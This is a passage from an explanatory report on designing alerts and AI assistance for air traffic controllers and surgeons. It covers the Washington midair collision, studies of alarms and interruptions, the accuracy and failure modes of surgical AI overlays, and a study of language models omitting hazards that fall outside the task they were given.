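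The controller was finishing an exchange with another helicopter when the alert began, and he called the Army helicopter about six seconds later. This was quick compared with the results of a study Homendy cites, in which expert tower controllers' average times to detect abnormal events ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. However, the alert may not have prompted his call, because he recalled noticing the conflict during his own scan. His assistant heard the alert while she was writing notes about helicopters. The supervisor, who had been on duty in that role for over two hours, did not recall the alert.

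The alert's design made the danger unnecessarily hard to identify. The software uses three methods to detect conflicts, but the alert looks and sounds the same whichever method triggers it, so the controller has to judge the severity himself. The tone was also audible during 18 of his transmissions in the half hour before the accident, although one long alert could have spanned several of them.

The most serious losses came at the last two steps. The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the airliner in sight, then told them to pass behind it. Procedures called for a safety alert to both crews, giving the other aircraft's position and an instruction such as a turn or climb. The investigators concluded that such an alert could have enabled either crew to avoid the collision. They also noted that the controller's question took less mental effort than an alert, which would have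 required him to work out a direction, a distance and a manoeuvre. The helicopter crew never heard the words "pass behind" because one of them pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking. The crew said again that they had the aircraft in sight.

An alert that displayed the direction, distance and a suitable turn, ready to read out, might have helped more than a louder alert, which would have done little about these problems. Nobody has tested such an alert on this case.

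The airliner's pilots had a similar problem. Their collision-avoidance system announced nearby traffic 19 seconds before the collision, when both pilots were busy lining up with the runway. They were trained not to manoeuvre on that announcement alone, and near the ground the system does not give its stronger warning, which tells pilots how to manoeuvre. In an NTSB simulation, a more capable system would have announced "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" 59 seconds before the collision.

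The tower's alert was a small part of the accident. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* attributes the accident first to the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach, its failure to act on warnings about the risk, and the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation. Other causes include the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the tower team's workload and missing safety alerts, and altimeter errors that the Army had not explained to its pilots. The report does not list the design of the tower's alert as a cause or contributing factor, but two of its 50 recommendations are that the FAA make alerts reflect the severity of the conflict and train controllers to use the new version.

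### Alerts that people do not see

Controllers sit close to large screens, so much of the display is in their peripheral vision. *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* (Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2014) tested five ways of drawing attention to an aircraft there. Thirty staff of a French aviation research centre, mostly engineers but including five controllers, guided an aircraft along a route by entering instructions. During the 20-minute session, each also had to click on 40 other aircraft when notifications appeared, eight for each design.

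| Design | What appears | Noticed, out of 240 | Accuracy in the guiding task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Static orange-red text in the aircraft's label | 220 (91.7%) | Little affected |
| Blinking colour | Blinking text in the label | 219 (91.3%) | Little affected |
| Moving box | Four yellow arrowheads pulsing around the label | 240 (100%) | Little affected |
| Halo | Circles that close in on the aircraft | 240 (100%) | Worse than with blinking text or the box |
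| Dimmed screen | Everything else darkens and the aircraft shakes | 240 (100%) | Worse than with either text design or the box |

All 41 misses involved coloured text, and blinking did not help. This is worrying because French controllers' screens already used both text designs, with blinking text reserved for urgent conflicts. People also took about three seconds longer to respond to the text designs than to the others. The moving box probably did better because it changed a larger area, moved in jerks, and was yellow, which people see better than red at the edge of their vision.

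The miss rate could well be higher at work. The participants expected a notification every half minute and had been told to answer it before anything else, whereas a controller may wait hours for a real conflict. Concentrating on one problem can also make people miss unexpected changes elsewhere, which *Red Alert* (Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais, 2020) calls attentional tunnelling.

The halo and the dimmed screen caught attention fastest but made people less accurate at guiding their aircraft. Participants found it hard to resume the task after the screen had dimmed, and said that two such alerts at once would be hard to manage. Imbert and colleagues recommend the box for ordinary use and would reserve the more intrusive designs for emergencies such as an imminent crash, which together would form a graded alert.

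### Sound, speech and touch

Sound reaches people wherever they are looking, but they can still fail to hear it, which is called inattentional deafness. When people did a version of the same guiding task while listening for an alarm tone, they failed to report 4.6% of the tones. Their brains responded more weakly to the missed tones than to tones played when they had no other task, which suggests that they had not just heard the alarm and put off answering.

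*A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2021) reports interviews with three former US controllers about the alarms they had worked with. The controllers complained that different hazards had identical sounds and that it was hard to tell which console an alarm came from. Some equipment alarms were so loud that controllers could not hear pilots, so people covered the speakers. Conflict alerts in US en-route centres had the opposite problem, as they made no sound and relied on a blinking display.

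Speech can tell the controller what kind of alert it is. Kearney, Li and Lin (2016), in *The Impact of Alerting Design on Air Traffic Controllers' Response*, tested this with 77 Irish controllers whose system used the same four beeps for three hazards. Half heard the beeps, and half heard a word such as "conflict" between two beeps. The controllers then marked the aircraft concerned on a picture of a radar screen. For conflicts, they took 5.2 seconds on average with the beeps and 2.6 seconds with the spoken alert. The gains were smaller for warnings about low altitude (3.7 against 2.8 seconds) and restricted airspace (3.1 against 2.7 seconds).

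Saving 2.6 seconds matters when an alert comes 26 seconds before a collision. But the controllers in this experiment were waiting for the alert and had no pilots to listen to. At Washington, a spoken "conflict" would have started during a radio exchange. Different sounds for different hazards might give some of the same benefit without competing with speech.

An alert delivered by touch, such as a vibration, doesn't add to a crowded screen or a busy radio channel. Ruskin and colleagues cite research in which combining touch with a visual signal worked best for people with a high workload and several tasks. They also warn that an unexpected vibration can startle people, and that touch alerts need their own trials in air traffic control before anyone adopts them there.

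The table below compares the channels. The entries for surgery are mostly inferences from how surgeons work, because the experiments above used control tasks.

| Channel | Where it fails in a control room | Where it fails in an operating room |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | At the edge of vision, or in a sunlit tower | When the person is looking at the patient or another screen, or the colour resembles tissue |
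| Motion | When several alerts move at once | When the camera moves, so that everything on the screen moves |
| Sound | When alarms sound alike or drown out pilots | When monitors, pumps and ventilators are all sounding |
| Speech | While a pilot or colleague is talking | While the team is calling out instructions |
| Touch | When the controller isn't wearing the device | When a vibration startles someone holding an instrument |

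No channel is reliable alone. For an urgent conflict, a moving mark beside the aircraft and a distinctive sound would compensate for each other's weaknesses. But using every channel for every message would recreate the problem the former controllers described.

### Alarms that the whole operating room hears

*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports an average of 11.7 alarms per patient. The rate was 7.4 an hour on weekdays and 12.6 at weekends, when the unit did only emergency operations. Counts from other studies vary widely. The paper cites one that recorded 25 alarms an hour during a gynaecological procedure and another that recorded 7.5 audible alarms per patient over four kinds of surgery.

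Staff in the gynaecological unit silenced or acknowledged only 19% of alarms. This figure does not measure how many alarms needed action, because some stopped by themselves and clinicians may have treated patients without touching the monitor. The researchers used stored data, so they could not check what was happening to the patients.

*Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* gives a more direct figure from an audit in intensive care, where staff acted on 30,023 of 600,452 patient-monitor alarms in a month, or 5%. The figure may not apply to surgery, where an anaesthetist stays with one patient throughout and may deal with a problem before or after an alarm without any record of it. But both sets of figures suggest that most alarms interrupt people without changing what they do. *Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue*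 describes how long exposure to many alarms can cause alarm fatigue, in which staff become less sensitive to alarms and ignore them or respond late.

Broadcasting an alarm to everyone in the room interrupts people who can't act on it. If five people hear 12 alarms during an operation, and only one of them can act on each, 48 of the 60 interruptions reach someone who can't help. A surgeon placing a clip can't refill an infusion pump, but she still has to work out that the pump's alarm isn't for her.

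*Extended Reality for Enhancing Surgery* (Zachmann, Haddawy and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each member of the surgical team lightweight display glasses. The surgeon would see anatomy, the anaesthetist would see vital signs and alarms, and the scrub nurse might see the count of remaining instruments. Changes that matter to everyone would appear on every display. The proposal is a research agenda and the system is untested. The hardest problem is deciding what to leave out. Zachmann and colleagues want people to be able to rearrange their displays during an operation without hiding anything critical, and suggest trying the idea first in a virtual operating room.

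Hospitals could target messages with simpler equipment. A pump alarm could go to the anaesthetist's earpiece, and a warning about the bile duct could appear on the surgeon's screen beside the clip. But when only one person gets an alarm, colleagues can't step in if that person misses it. Ruskin and colleagues note that controllers also learn about developing traffic by overhearing one another. A sensible compromise is to alert only the person who can act, then sound the alarm in the whole room if that person doesn't respond in time. If the danger is fast-moving, the whole room may need to hear the alarm immediately.

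### Choosing the moment

An assistant can time an interruption in four ways. An immediate interruption comes as soon as the assistant has something to report. In a negotiated one, a small mark shows that a message is waiting, and the person chooses when to open it. In a mediated one, software picks the moment, for example when the radio falls silent. A scheduled one comes at a fixed point, such as a shift handover or the team's check before the first incision.

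The choice depends on what waiting would cost. The assistant should interrupt now if the expected harm from delay is greater than the disruption that the delay would avoid:

probability of hazard × harm from waiting > disruption now − disruption later

Suppose a controller is listening to a pilot's readback that will end in 20 seconds. Interrupting her now does 5 units of harm because she may miss a mistake, while interrupting her afterwards does 1. The assistant should therefore wait unless the expected harm from the delay is more than 4 units. If a loss of separation is certain but eight minutes away, the 20-second delay might do 0.1 units of harm, so the message should wait. If it is 40 seconds away, the delay might do 50 units, so the assistant should interrupt. But if the closer conflict has only a 1% chance of being real, the expected harm is 0.5 units, and the message should wait.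 These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate, especially for the harm done by interrupting.

Some evidence supports delaying doubtful alerts. Ruskin and colleagues cite work by Hansen and others in which people performed better when low-priority signals that were likely to be false were slightly delayed. Timing also matters for reminders. Ruskin and colleagues describe an experiment by Loft, Smith and Bhaskara in which a reminder that flashed when it was time to accept a particular aircraft reduced forgetting and improved other work, but reminders not tied to the aircraft's arrival did not help.

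Negotiated timing, which lets the controller choose when to respond, suits most messages from her assistant because she knows what else she is doing. Imbert and colleagues cite earlier research in which interruptions were more harmful when people couldn't memorize the important parts of their task before switching. But the controller may never notice the mark that signals a message, as happened with one in twelve static text notifications. She also needs to know how long she can wait. Ruskin and colleagues suggest a bar under the aircraft's label that shows the time left before she must act.

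Mediated timing, in which software chooses when to interrupt, needs a deadline. At Washington there was a transmission about every four seconds, so software waiting for a long enough pause might have waited until the aircraft collided. Once the remaining time approaches what the controller, pilot and aircraft need to respond, the assistant has to interrupt whatever is going on.

An assistant should use scheduled times only for information that can't become urgent before then, such as tomorrow's maintenance or a routine summary for the next shift.

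### Can sensors find a better moment?

Ideally, software would know when a person is busy and whether they have noticed an alert. Eye tracking can help with the second. *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware* (Li, Li and Lyu, 2025) used it to sort controllers' responses to warnings into four types. The best model reached 80% precision, so roughly one in five of its classifications was wrong. Missed warnings are probably much rarer in real work than in the study, so a larger share of the "missed" classifications would be wrong, for the same reason that most alerts about rare hazards are false.

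That may be good enough for deciding whether to repeat an alert, because an unnecessary repeat does little harm if the alert is discreet. But a controller can look at a warning without taking it in, so a glance should not count as an acknowledgement or cancel the alert. Leaving the warning on continuously also has a drawback. Li and colleagues found that continuous warnings helped controllers anticipate what would happen next but made them less aware of the warnings themselves.

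Physiological signals are less suited to finding a gap of a few seconds. CODA, for instance, estimates workload once a minute, which might be often enough to decide how much to hand over but not to detect whether a pilot is speaking.

Radio transmissions are a simpler way to detect where a controller's attention is. Homendy's testimony cites research showing that voice communication reliably draws a controller's attention to the aircraft involved, and the investigators used the transmissions to infer what the Washington controller was attending to. An assistant could make this inference in real time. If the controller were talking to a helicopter 16 miles to the west while two aircraft converged near the runway, the assistant could signal that conflict more strongly than one involving the aircraft she was already talking to. In surgery, software that tracks instruments in the video could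 hold back routine messages while the surgeon closes a clip. Both ideas need testing with people doing the full job, partly to measure how often the software classifies a silent but busy moment as a free one.

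## Guidance drawn on the surgeon's view

A surgeon can't put off looking at an overlay the way she might put off reading a message, because the overlay is drawn over her view of the tissue she is operating on. An error in the overlay may be obvious or invisible, depending on which step of the software caused it.

### From video frame to overlay

The camera sends the software a stream of still images called frames. A neural network segments each frame, which means it works out which pixels belong to which structure. It gives every pixel a score for each label it has learned, such as "main bile duct" or "liver".

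A surgeon can't read thousands of scores while operating, so the software applies a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.5, it colours a pixel that scores 0.51 for the main bile duct but not one that scores 0.49. On the screen, the pixel that scored 0.49 looks the same as one that scored 0.01. A lower cut-off would colour more of the duct, but also more of the tissue around it. Missing a stretch of the main bile duct is usually worse than colouring a few extra millimetres, which is a reason to set a low cut-off for that label.

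Scores vary from frame to frame, so an overlay based on single frames would flicker. Developers can steady it by mixing each new score with earlier ones:

smoothed score = (*a* × new score) + ((1 − *a*) × previous smoothed score)

Suppose a pixel on the duct has been scoring 0.9, then smoke covers it and its new scores drop to 0.1. If *a* is 0.3, the smoothed score falls to 0.66 and then 0.49, so the colour disappears on the second smoky frame. If *a* is 0.1, the colour lasts until the seventh. At nine frames a second, the colour stays on the hidden tissue for about 0.2 seconds in the first case and 0.8 seconds in the second.

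The software takes time to process each image and draw a tint or outline on the video. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI for gallbladder removal, cites one system that needed 0.18 seconds per image and another that needed 0.06. If the camera moves across the tissue at 2 centimetres a second, a delay of 0.18 seconds puts the marking 3.6 millimetres out of place, and a healthy main bile duct is only about 6 millimetres wide. The software could delay the video until the marking is ready, but then the surgeon would see her own instruments move late.

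The table gives the likely effects of four common disturbances, though systems will differ in detail.

| Disturbance | Scores and cut-off | Smoothing | Drawing and delay | What the surgeon sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | Scores fall below the cut-off | Earlier scores keep the colour on briefly | Colour lies over haze | Colour that lingers, then shrinks or vanishes |
| Blood | Covered pixels lose their label or get a wrong one | Bridges a brief splash but not a pool | The edge follows the blood | A gap in the duct, or a false edge |
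| Unusual anatomy | The wrong structure may score high | The error is steady, so smoothing doesn't remove it | Colour is crisp | A steady, sharp overlay on the wrong structure |
| Camera movement | Blur lowers the scores | Scores from different tissue mix | Colour arrives late | Colour that trails behind the tissue |

Unusual anatomy is the most dangerous case because nothing on the screen looks wrong. A surgeon can see smoke and ignore the coloured overlay until the smoke clears. Cosma and colleagues found that few studies had tested software on scarred or bleeding tissue, and that developers rarely tested it systematically with smoke or a dirty lens.

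High scores on familiar images are weak evidence that the software will work on new ones. In one study in the review, the software's colouring closely matched the correct areas on images from a public collection (an overlap of 0.96 out of 1), but it missed much of the anatomy on images from elsewhere. The researchers had split the collection image by image, so nearly identical frames from one operation could appear in both the training and the test data.

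### Mistaking one duct for another

The main bile duct carries bile from the liver to the intestine, and a side branch called the cystic duct connects it to the gallbladder. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct and the artery that supplies the gallbladder. If she cuts the main duct instead, bile can leak into the abdomen, and the patient may face infection, repeated operations and liver damage.

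Major injuries occur in roughly 0.15% to 0.36% of these operations, according to Cosma and colleagues. They cite an analysis of 252 bile duct injuries, 97% of which were caused primarily by a visual illusion. Typically, the surgeon mistook the main duct for the cystic duct and then cut it as planned. Better manual skill would have prevented few of these injuries, so an assistant that marks anatomy addresses the right problem.

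Surgeons already have a check against this mistake, called the critical view of safety. Before cutting anything, the surgeon clears the tissue around the ducts, separates the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and confirms that exactly two structures enter the gallbladder. Surgeons don't always achieve this view, and severe inflammation can make it unsafe to try.

Some assistants colour the ducts, some assess whether the surgeon has achieved the critical view, and others mark zones where cutting is relatively safe or dangerous. Small ducts are hard to detect. An early system scored 0.32 out of 1 for the main bile duct and 0.07 for the cystic duct. Yet two expert surgeons judged its display valid in 22 of 23 test videos, which suggests that surgeons' approval is a poor test of accuracy.

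Overall accuracy can mislead too. One system in the review used a fluorescent dye that makes bile ducts glow. It detected the main duct in 465 of the 468 short clips that showed it, but also reported a duct in 25 of the 31 clips that did not. Its accuracy was still 94%, because nearly every clip contained the duct.

### Constant colour or a prompt before the clip

With continuous colouring, the assistant tints the duct whenever it recognises it. The surgeon sees the tint while she dissects, which is when she decides which duct is which. But the tint covers surface detail she needs to judge the tissue.

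A prompt appears only at a decision point. For example, the assistant could ask the surgeon to confirm the critical view when she brings in a clip. Cosma and colleagues suggest that a prompt may be easier to interpret than a permanently coloured image, but warn that it may be useless if it appears after a dangerous movement has begun.

Software has had trouble identifying when the surgeon cuts the cystic duct. EndoDigest, which searches recorded operations for that moment, was off by an average of 63 seconds in its first test and 124 seconds in a later one at four centres. Timing is harder for a live assistant because it must prompt the surgeon before the cut, and a two-minute error could put the prompt after it. A simpler trigger would be the appearance of the clip-placing instrument on the screen.

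A prompt may also come too late to change the surgeon's mind, because she may already be sure she has the right duct. Asking her to point out the two structures that enter the gallbladder would probably test that belief better than a yes-or-no question. A sensible design might offer colour on request during dissection and a prompt before she applies the clip, but Cosma and colleagues cite no trial that compares these options.

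### Visible, inferred and "safe"

Cosma and colleagues advise designers to distinguish structures confirmed as visible from those whose position the software has inferred. If the main bile duct runs partly behind fat, an assistant might draw a solid outline around the exposed part and a dashed one around the estimated position of the rest. If the whole outline were solid, the surgeon might not realise that the position of the hidden part was inferred.

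The distinction matters even more when the overlay comes from a scan. In July 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Smith+Nephew's TESSA, a system for keyhole joint surgery. Eydis (2026), in *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform*, reports that AI turns a scan taken before the operation into a 3D model, which the system lays over the live video. The model can include structures the camera can't see, but it can be out of date if tissue has moved or the surgeon has removed some of it.

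The review also warns against "green-light language" that implies permission to cut, and the same reasoning is a case against using the colour green. An assistant can recognise a visible duct, but it can't tell from the video that no other duct lies underneath. When researchers ran software that marks "Go" and "No-Go" zones on recordings of 11 operations with bile duct injuries, some of the movements that caused injury fell inside the Go zone. A surgeon who had seen that zone in green might have felt more confident making those movements.

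Changing the colour does not solve this if the meaning stays the same. EUREKAα, a Japanese system, uses light blue for loose connective tissue, which it presents as a layer the surgeon can dissect. A surgeon who uses the blue to decide where to cut is still treating it as permission, even though blue may suggest permission less strongly than green does.

Cosma and colleagues want surgeons to be able to hide the overlay and see the plain video. A foot pedal would let the surgeon do this without putting down an instrument. The screen should still show that the overlay is hidden, so that nobody thinks the assistant found nothing.

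### How surgeons want certainty shown

In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) asked 47 neurosurgeons in 12 countries to rate five additions to an overlay. All five appeared on the same still image from an operation on the pituitary gland, which lies close to the carotid arteries and the optic nerves.

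| Display | What it shows | Average rating (higher is better) | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | How sure the software is at each point, in colour | 4.18 | Clutters the view |
| Certainty score | A percentage for each structure | 4.08 | Doesn't show which part is doubtful |
| Scene similarity score | How closely the scene resembles the training images | 3.80 | One number for the whole scene is too general |
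| Nearest neighbours | Two similar training images | 3.68 | Too much to look at |
| Saliency map | Which regions most influenced the software | 3.62 | Doesn't show whether the software is right |

The surgeons rated both certainty displays significantly higher than the other three. When they ranked the displays, they did not place saliency maps or nearest neighbours significantly above an overlay with no explanation. They tended to see numbers as more practical during surgery and maps as better for teaching. But with a number, surgeons must still decide how much certainty is enough. One asked, "is 75% certain good enough to allow you to drill next to carotid?"

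These preferences could lead designers to leave out a useful warning. Khan and colleagues note that the certainty scores used in live surgery so far reflect how ambiguous the scene is to the software, not how unfamiliar it is. The similarity score is meant to catch unfamiliar scenes, but the surgeons liked it less. Khan and colleagues suggest that it may be partly redundant because some certainty estimates also reveal unfamiliar scenes. However, the methods that produce those estimates often have to analyse each frame several times, which is difficult to do live. A small "unfamiliar scene" mark that appears only when needed might address the surgeons' objection to another permanent number.

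The study shows only what participants preferred. The researchers drew the displays by hand with invented values, and nobody operated while reading them. A certainty map that looks clear on a still image could be distracting when the camera moves and the map's colours change with every frame.

### What surgeons miss while following an overlay

An accurate overlay can still do harm by drawing attention away from everything else. *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation* (Dixon, Daly and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 32 surgeons and trainees, who steered a camera to a target inside the nose of a cadaver model. Fifteen of them used augmented reality, which drew outlines of hidden structures such as the carotid arteries over the camera's image, and the other 17 saw the plain image. The researchers had left a screw in view and had arranged for an optic nerve to hang into the sinus, where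 an instrument could damage it.

The group with outlines navigated more accurately, but only one of the 15 noticed the screw and none noticed the nerve. Of the 17 with the plain image, 12 noticed at least one of the two. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to see something visible but unexpected while concentrating on a task.

Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) reviewed this experiment and three later ones in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*. Only four of the 32 people in the 2013 experiment said at first that they had noticed anything unusual, but more reported the screw or the nerve when the researchers asked about specific findings. Hults and colleagues object that the paper doesn't specify which question counted. Someone who had noticed one object might also have started looking for others. These criticisms are fair, but they don't easily explain such a large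 difference, because both groups answered the same questions.

The later experiments give partial support. In a second experiment, Dixon and colleagues gave 50 surgeons and trainees the same navigation information. Eight of 25 noticed the screw when the information was on the camera's image, compared with 15 of 25 when it was on a separate monitor. Almost nobody in either group noticed the nerve. In an experiment by Marcus and colleagues, nine of ten novices without guidance noticed a stray surgical clip, compared with two of ten with a solid overlay and four of ten with a wire-mesh overlay, an overlay shown on demand, or guidance on a separate screen.

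The fourth experiment, by Hughes-Hallett and colleagues, found no such effect. Seventy-three surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation, and about a quarter noticed a swab at the edge of the picture, whether or not the video had an overlay. Workload made a large difference. Three of the 39 who were counting instrument movements noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who were only watching.

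The participants in that experiment did not have to navigate, so they had little reason to follow the overlay. Together, the results suggest that following guidance narrows attention, and that drawing the guidance on the image may make this worse. If so, neither improving the overlay's appearance nor moving it to another screen will solve the problem. The experiments used small groups and tested image guidance in general, not AI that relabels live video. Even so, a team using an overlay would be wise to have someone other than the surgeon watch the plain image, particularly when the surgeon is concentrating on the coloured area.

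### Do overlays help patients?

Overlays can change surgeons' decisions. In one experiment reviewed by Cosma and colleagues, surgeons changed 26.9% of their answers about recorded operations after seeing an overlay, and assessors judged 70% of those changes safer. In a small randomised experiment on choosing where to cut, also using videos, marking danger zones raised the share of correct choices from 58% to 90%.

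There is much less evidence from real operations. Of the 39 studies that Cosma and colleagues examined in detail, 24 tested the software only on the developers' own data. Eight tested it on data from other hospitals or a later period, six tried it in operating rooms, and one followed a system in routine use. In that last study, 15 of 18 surgeons improved their scores for achieving the critical view after three hospitals introduced the SurgSmart software, but there was no comparison group.

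None of the 39 studies showed fewer bile duct injuries or any other benefit to patients. Such a benefit would be hard to detect. If 0.3% of patients suffer a major injury, a trial would need about 31,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that an assistant halved the risk.

The first study of surgical outcomes with a real-time assistant concerns groin hernias. In *Intraoperative real-time recognition of dissectible layers by artificial intelligence*, Mita, Mineta and colleagues (2026) compared 54 keyhole repairs done with the assistant EUREKAα to 454 earlier ones done without it. They then matched 53 patients from each group by age, sex, health and type of hernia. The average operation took 38.5 minutes with the assistant and 49.2 without it. Two patients in each matched group had complications.

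The 11-minute difference is large, but the study can't show that the assistant caused it. One surgeon performed all 508 operations. He worked without the assistant from February 2020, then used it for every eligible operation after the hospital introduced it in May 2025. The difference may therefore partly reflect his added experience. Mita and colleagues acknowledge this but do not give the times year by year, so readers can't tell whether his operations were already getting shorter. The study also left out emergencies and repeat operations, where tissue layers are harder to identify.

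The assistant's accuracy gives another reason for caution. In an earlier evaluation that Mita and colleagues cite, EUREKAα had a recall of 0.53, meaning that it coloured about half of the tissue that it should have. Its Dice coefficient, which also penalises colouring the wrong tissue, was 0.46:

Dice coefficient = 2 × correctly coloured area ÷ (coloured area + area that should be coloured)

Software that should have coloured 1,000 pixels but coloured 1,300, 530 of them correctly, would get both of these scores. Loose connective tissue has no sharp edge, so a partly matching overlay could still point a surgeon to the right layer. But an expert who had already done hundreds of these repairs probably didn't need much help finding it. Mita and colleagues suggest that the colour also helped him show the camera assistant where he was working. That could save time even if he learned nothing about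 the anatomy from the overlay. Giving the camera assistant a pointer instead would be an easy way to test this.

### Reports of harm

The best-known reports of harm concern TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its seller, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that the software would use machine learning. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in Tuoi Tre News, counted eight reports to the FDA in about the first three years of the device's use, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. The FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events after AI was added.

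These reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most allege that TruDi gave surgeons the wrong position for instruments inside the patient's head. One describes a punctured skull base, and two describe strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence linking the device or its AI to any injury.

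The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure how much more dangerous the device became. Reports rose from eight in three years to 100 in about four, roughly nine times as many per year. If hospitals were also using TruDi nine times as often, the number of reports per operation would not have changed. Reuters doesn't say how many operations used it. The FDA also cautions that it may receive several reports about one incident, and that reports often lack detail and can't by themselves establish blame.

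Even if a report is right that the displayed position was wrong, the AI may not have been at fault. Acclarent said the machine learning identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points. Most of the alleged errors concern the instrument's position, which could be wrong because of a fault in the tracking equipment. The lawsuits dispute this separation between the AI and the tracking equipment, and one alleges that the AI made the whole navigation system less reliable.

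Reports about other AI devices are no easier to interpret. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices, but only about 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The rest could include many failures unrelated to AI and some AI errors that the person reporting did not recognise.

Investigators would need to compare the position on the screen with the instrument's true position at the time of a TruDi injury, and then find which part of the system produced any error, to establish the injury's cause. The lawsuits may reveal this evidence. Both were ongoing when Reuters published its investigation in February 2026, and a court order prevented its reporters from seeing the surgeon's records in one case and the supporting material in the other.

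## When the assistant fails silently or hands the work back

All the alerts discussed so far depend on the assistant detecting a problem. If it misses one, a controller who takes its silence to mean that all is well keeps working, and her screen may look normal. The table gives four kinds of fault that can cause this, with invented examples.

| Fault | Air traffic control | Surgery | What could reveal it |
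|---|---|---|---|
| Dead system | The conflict detector has crashed, but its last results are still on the screen | The overlay has crashed, and the plain video looks like tissue with nothing to mark | A sign of life |
| Stale data | The detector is working from positions that stopped updating 15 seconds ago | The overlay is marking a frozen image | The age of the data |
| Case outside its training | A closed airport sends traffic along routes that the assistant never learned | Scars from an earlier operation have moved the ducts | An independent monitor |
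| Hazard outside its task | The detector checks pairs of aircraft while one flight heads for closed airspace | The overlay labels ducts while blood collects at the edge of the picture | Stated limits, a second open-ended check, raw data |

### Why the assistant's own doubts are not enough

A confidence display can miss these faults because software can be confident about the wrong input. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studied failures in robots trained on four tasks, including picking up a needle and pulling back tissue. In ten runs, the researchers froze the camera image and tested two measures of the robot's own uncertainty: how widely its possible next movements varied, and how much three versions of its control software disagreed. Neither measure raised an alarm in any of these runs. A frozen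 image of a normal scene still looks normal, so it does little to raise the software's uncertainty.

Software can also fail when it is given unfamiliar images. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) describe a robot they built that removes the appendix of a live rabbit, using software that learned from surgeons' recorded movements. A second program was meant to recognise which of four phases the operation had reached. With the camera used in the live operations, its answer matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time, about as often as a random guess would. The team had seen similar trouble in an earlier test, so the surgeon selected each phase by keypress instead.

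A detector can also fail when the robot moves differently from the surgeon in its training data. *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control* (Fan, Eagleson and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that seals cuts in pig spleens outside the body. Its contact detector sometimes reported that an instrument was touching tissue when it was still above a pool of blood. The surgeon in the training videos usually approached from the side, with the instrument already close to the tissue, while the robot came down from above. So the detector may have learned that an instrument near blood means contact.

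### Hazards that a narrow task leaves out

An assistant can also have relevant information and leave it out because nobody asked for it. Shin tested seven commercial models for this in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (June 2026). The main experiment used 64 written descriptions of chest scans, each mentioning a lung nodule and an unrelated emergency, such as a collapsed lung putting pressure on the heart.

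When Shin asked for all significant findings, the four models in this experiment mentioned the emergency nearly every time. When Shin asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the emergency in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When Shin told the models to report only the nodule, they never mentioned it.

The 0% shows obedience, since the instruction ruled out any warning. The results for the detailed work-up are more worrying, because a doctor could easily ask for one without meaning to exclude an emergency. But those results may be somewhat too low, because the AI judges were given only the first 1,500 characters of each answer. When Shin repeated the test three weeks later with whole answers, the two OpenAI models mentioned the emergency in 19% to 20% of cases, though the models could also have changed in those weeks.

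Newer or larger models were not reliably better. On 24 of the scenarios, GPT-5 never mentioned the emergency when given a narrow task, although many of its answers were empty and only nine pairs of answers were usable for the nodule work-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96%, including 96% when the instructions forbade it and said any mention would count as a failure. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model will still mention emergencies after an upgrade or a change of supplier.

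The effect was weaker for hazards that stand out. In 36 driving scenarios, models asked about the vehicle ahead still mentioned a separate danger, such as a child entering the road, in 58% to 97% of cases. The effect also appeared with images. Shin made 48 images by adding a star or a faint disc to pictures of the chest, then asked the models to count ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but reported it 96% of the time when asked to describe everything.

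These results apply most directly to language models that answer questions or draft reports. Even for those models, the evidence is limited because the scenarios were artificial, the text already stated the emergency, and no clinician was present to notice it. A conflict detector or a duct overlay is more limited, because it can't report a hazard its designers left out. In a control room, the closest match would be a controller asking a language model whether a direct route avoids restricted areas. The model might correctly answer yes without mentioning that the flight's altitude data are missing.

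A developer could try adding a standing instruction to report any urgent hazard as well, which Shin's three instructions did not include. Shin also tested a second model that reread each case and looked for omissions. It caught all 24 emergencies that GPT-4o mini had left out, but raised false alerts in three of 24 cases that contained no emergency. At that rate, if 10 of every 1,000 reports omitted an emergency, the second model would raise about 124 false alerts along with the 10 true ones. None of the three false alerts invented an emergency, however, so a radiologist could probably dismiss such alerts quickly.

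### Protection that does not depend on the assistant noticing

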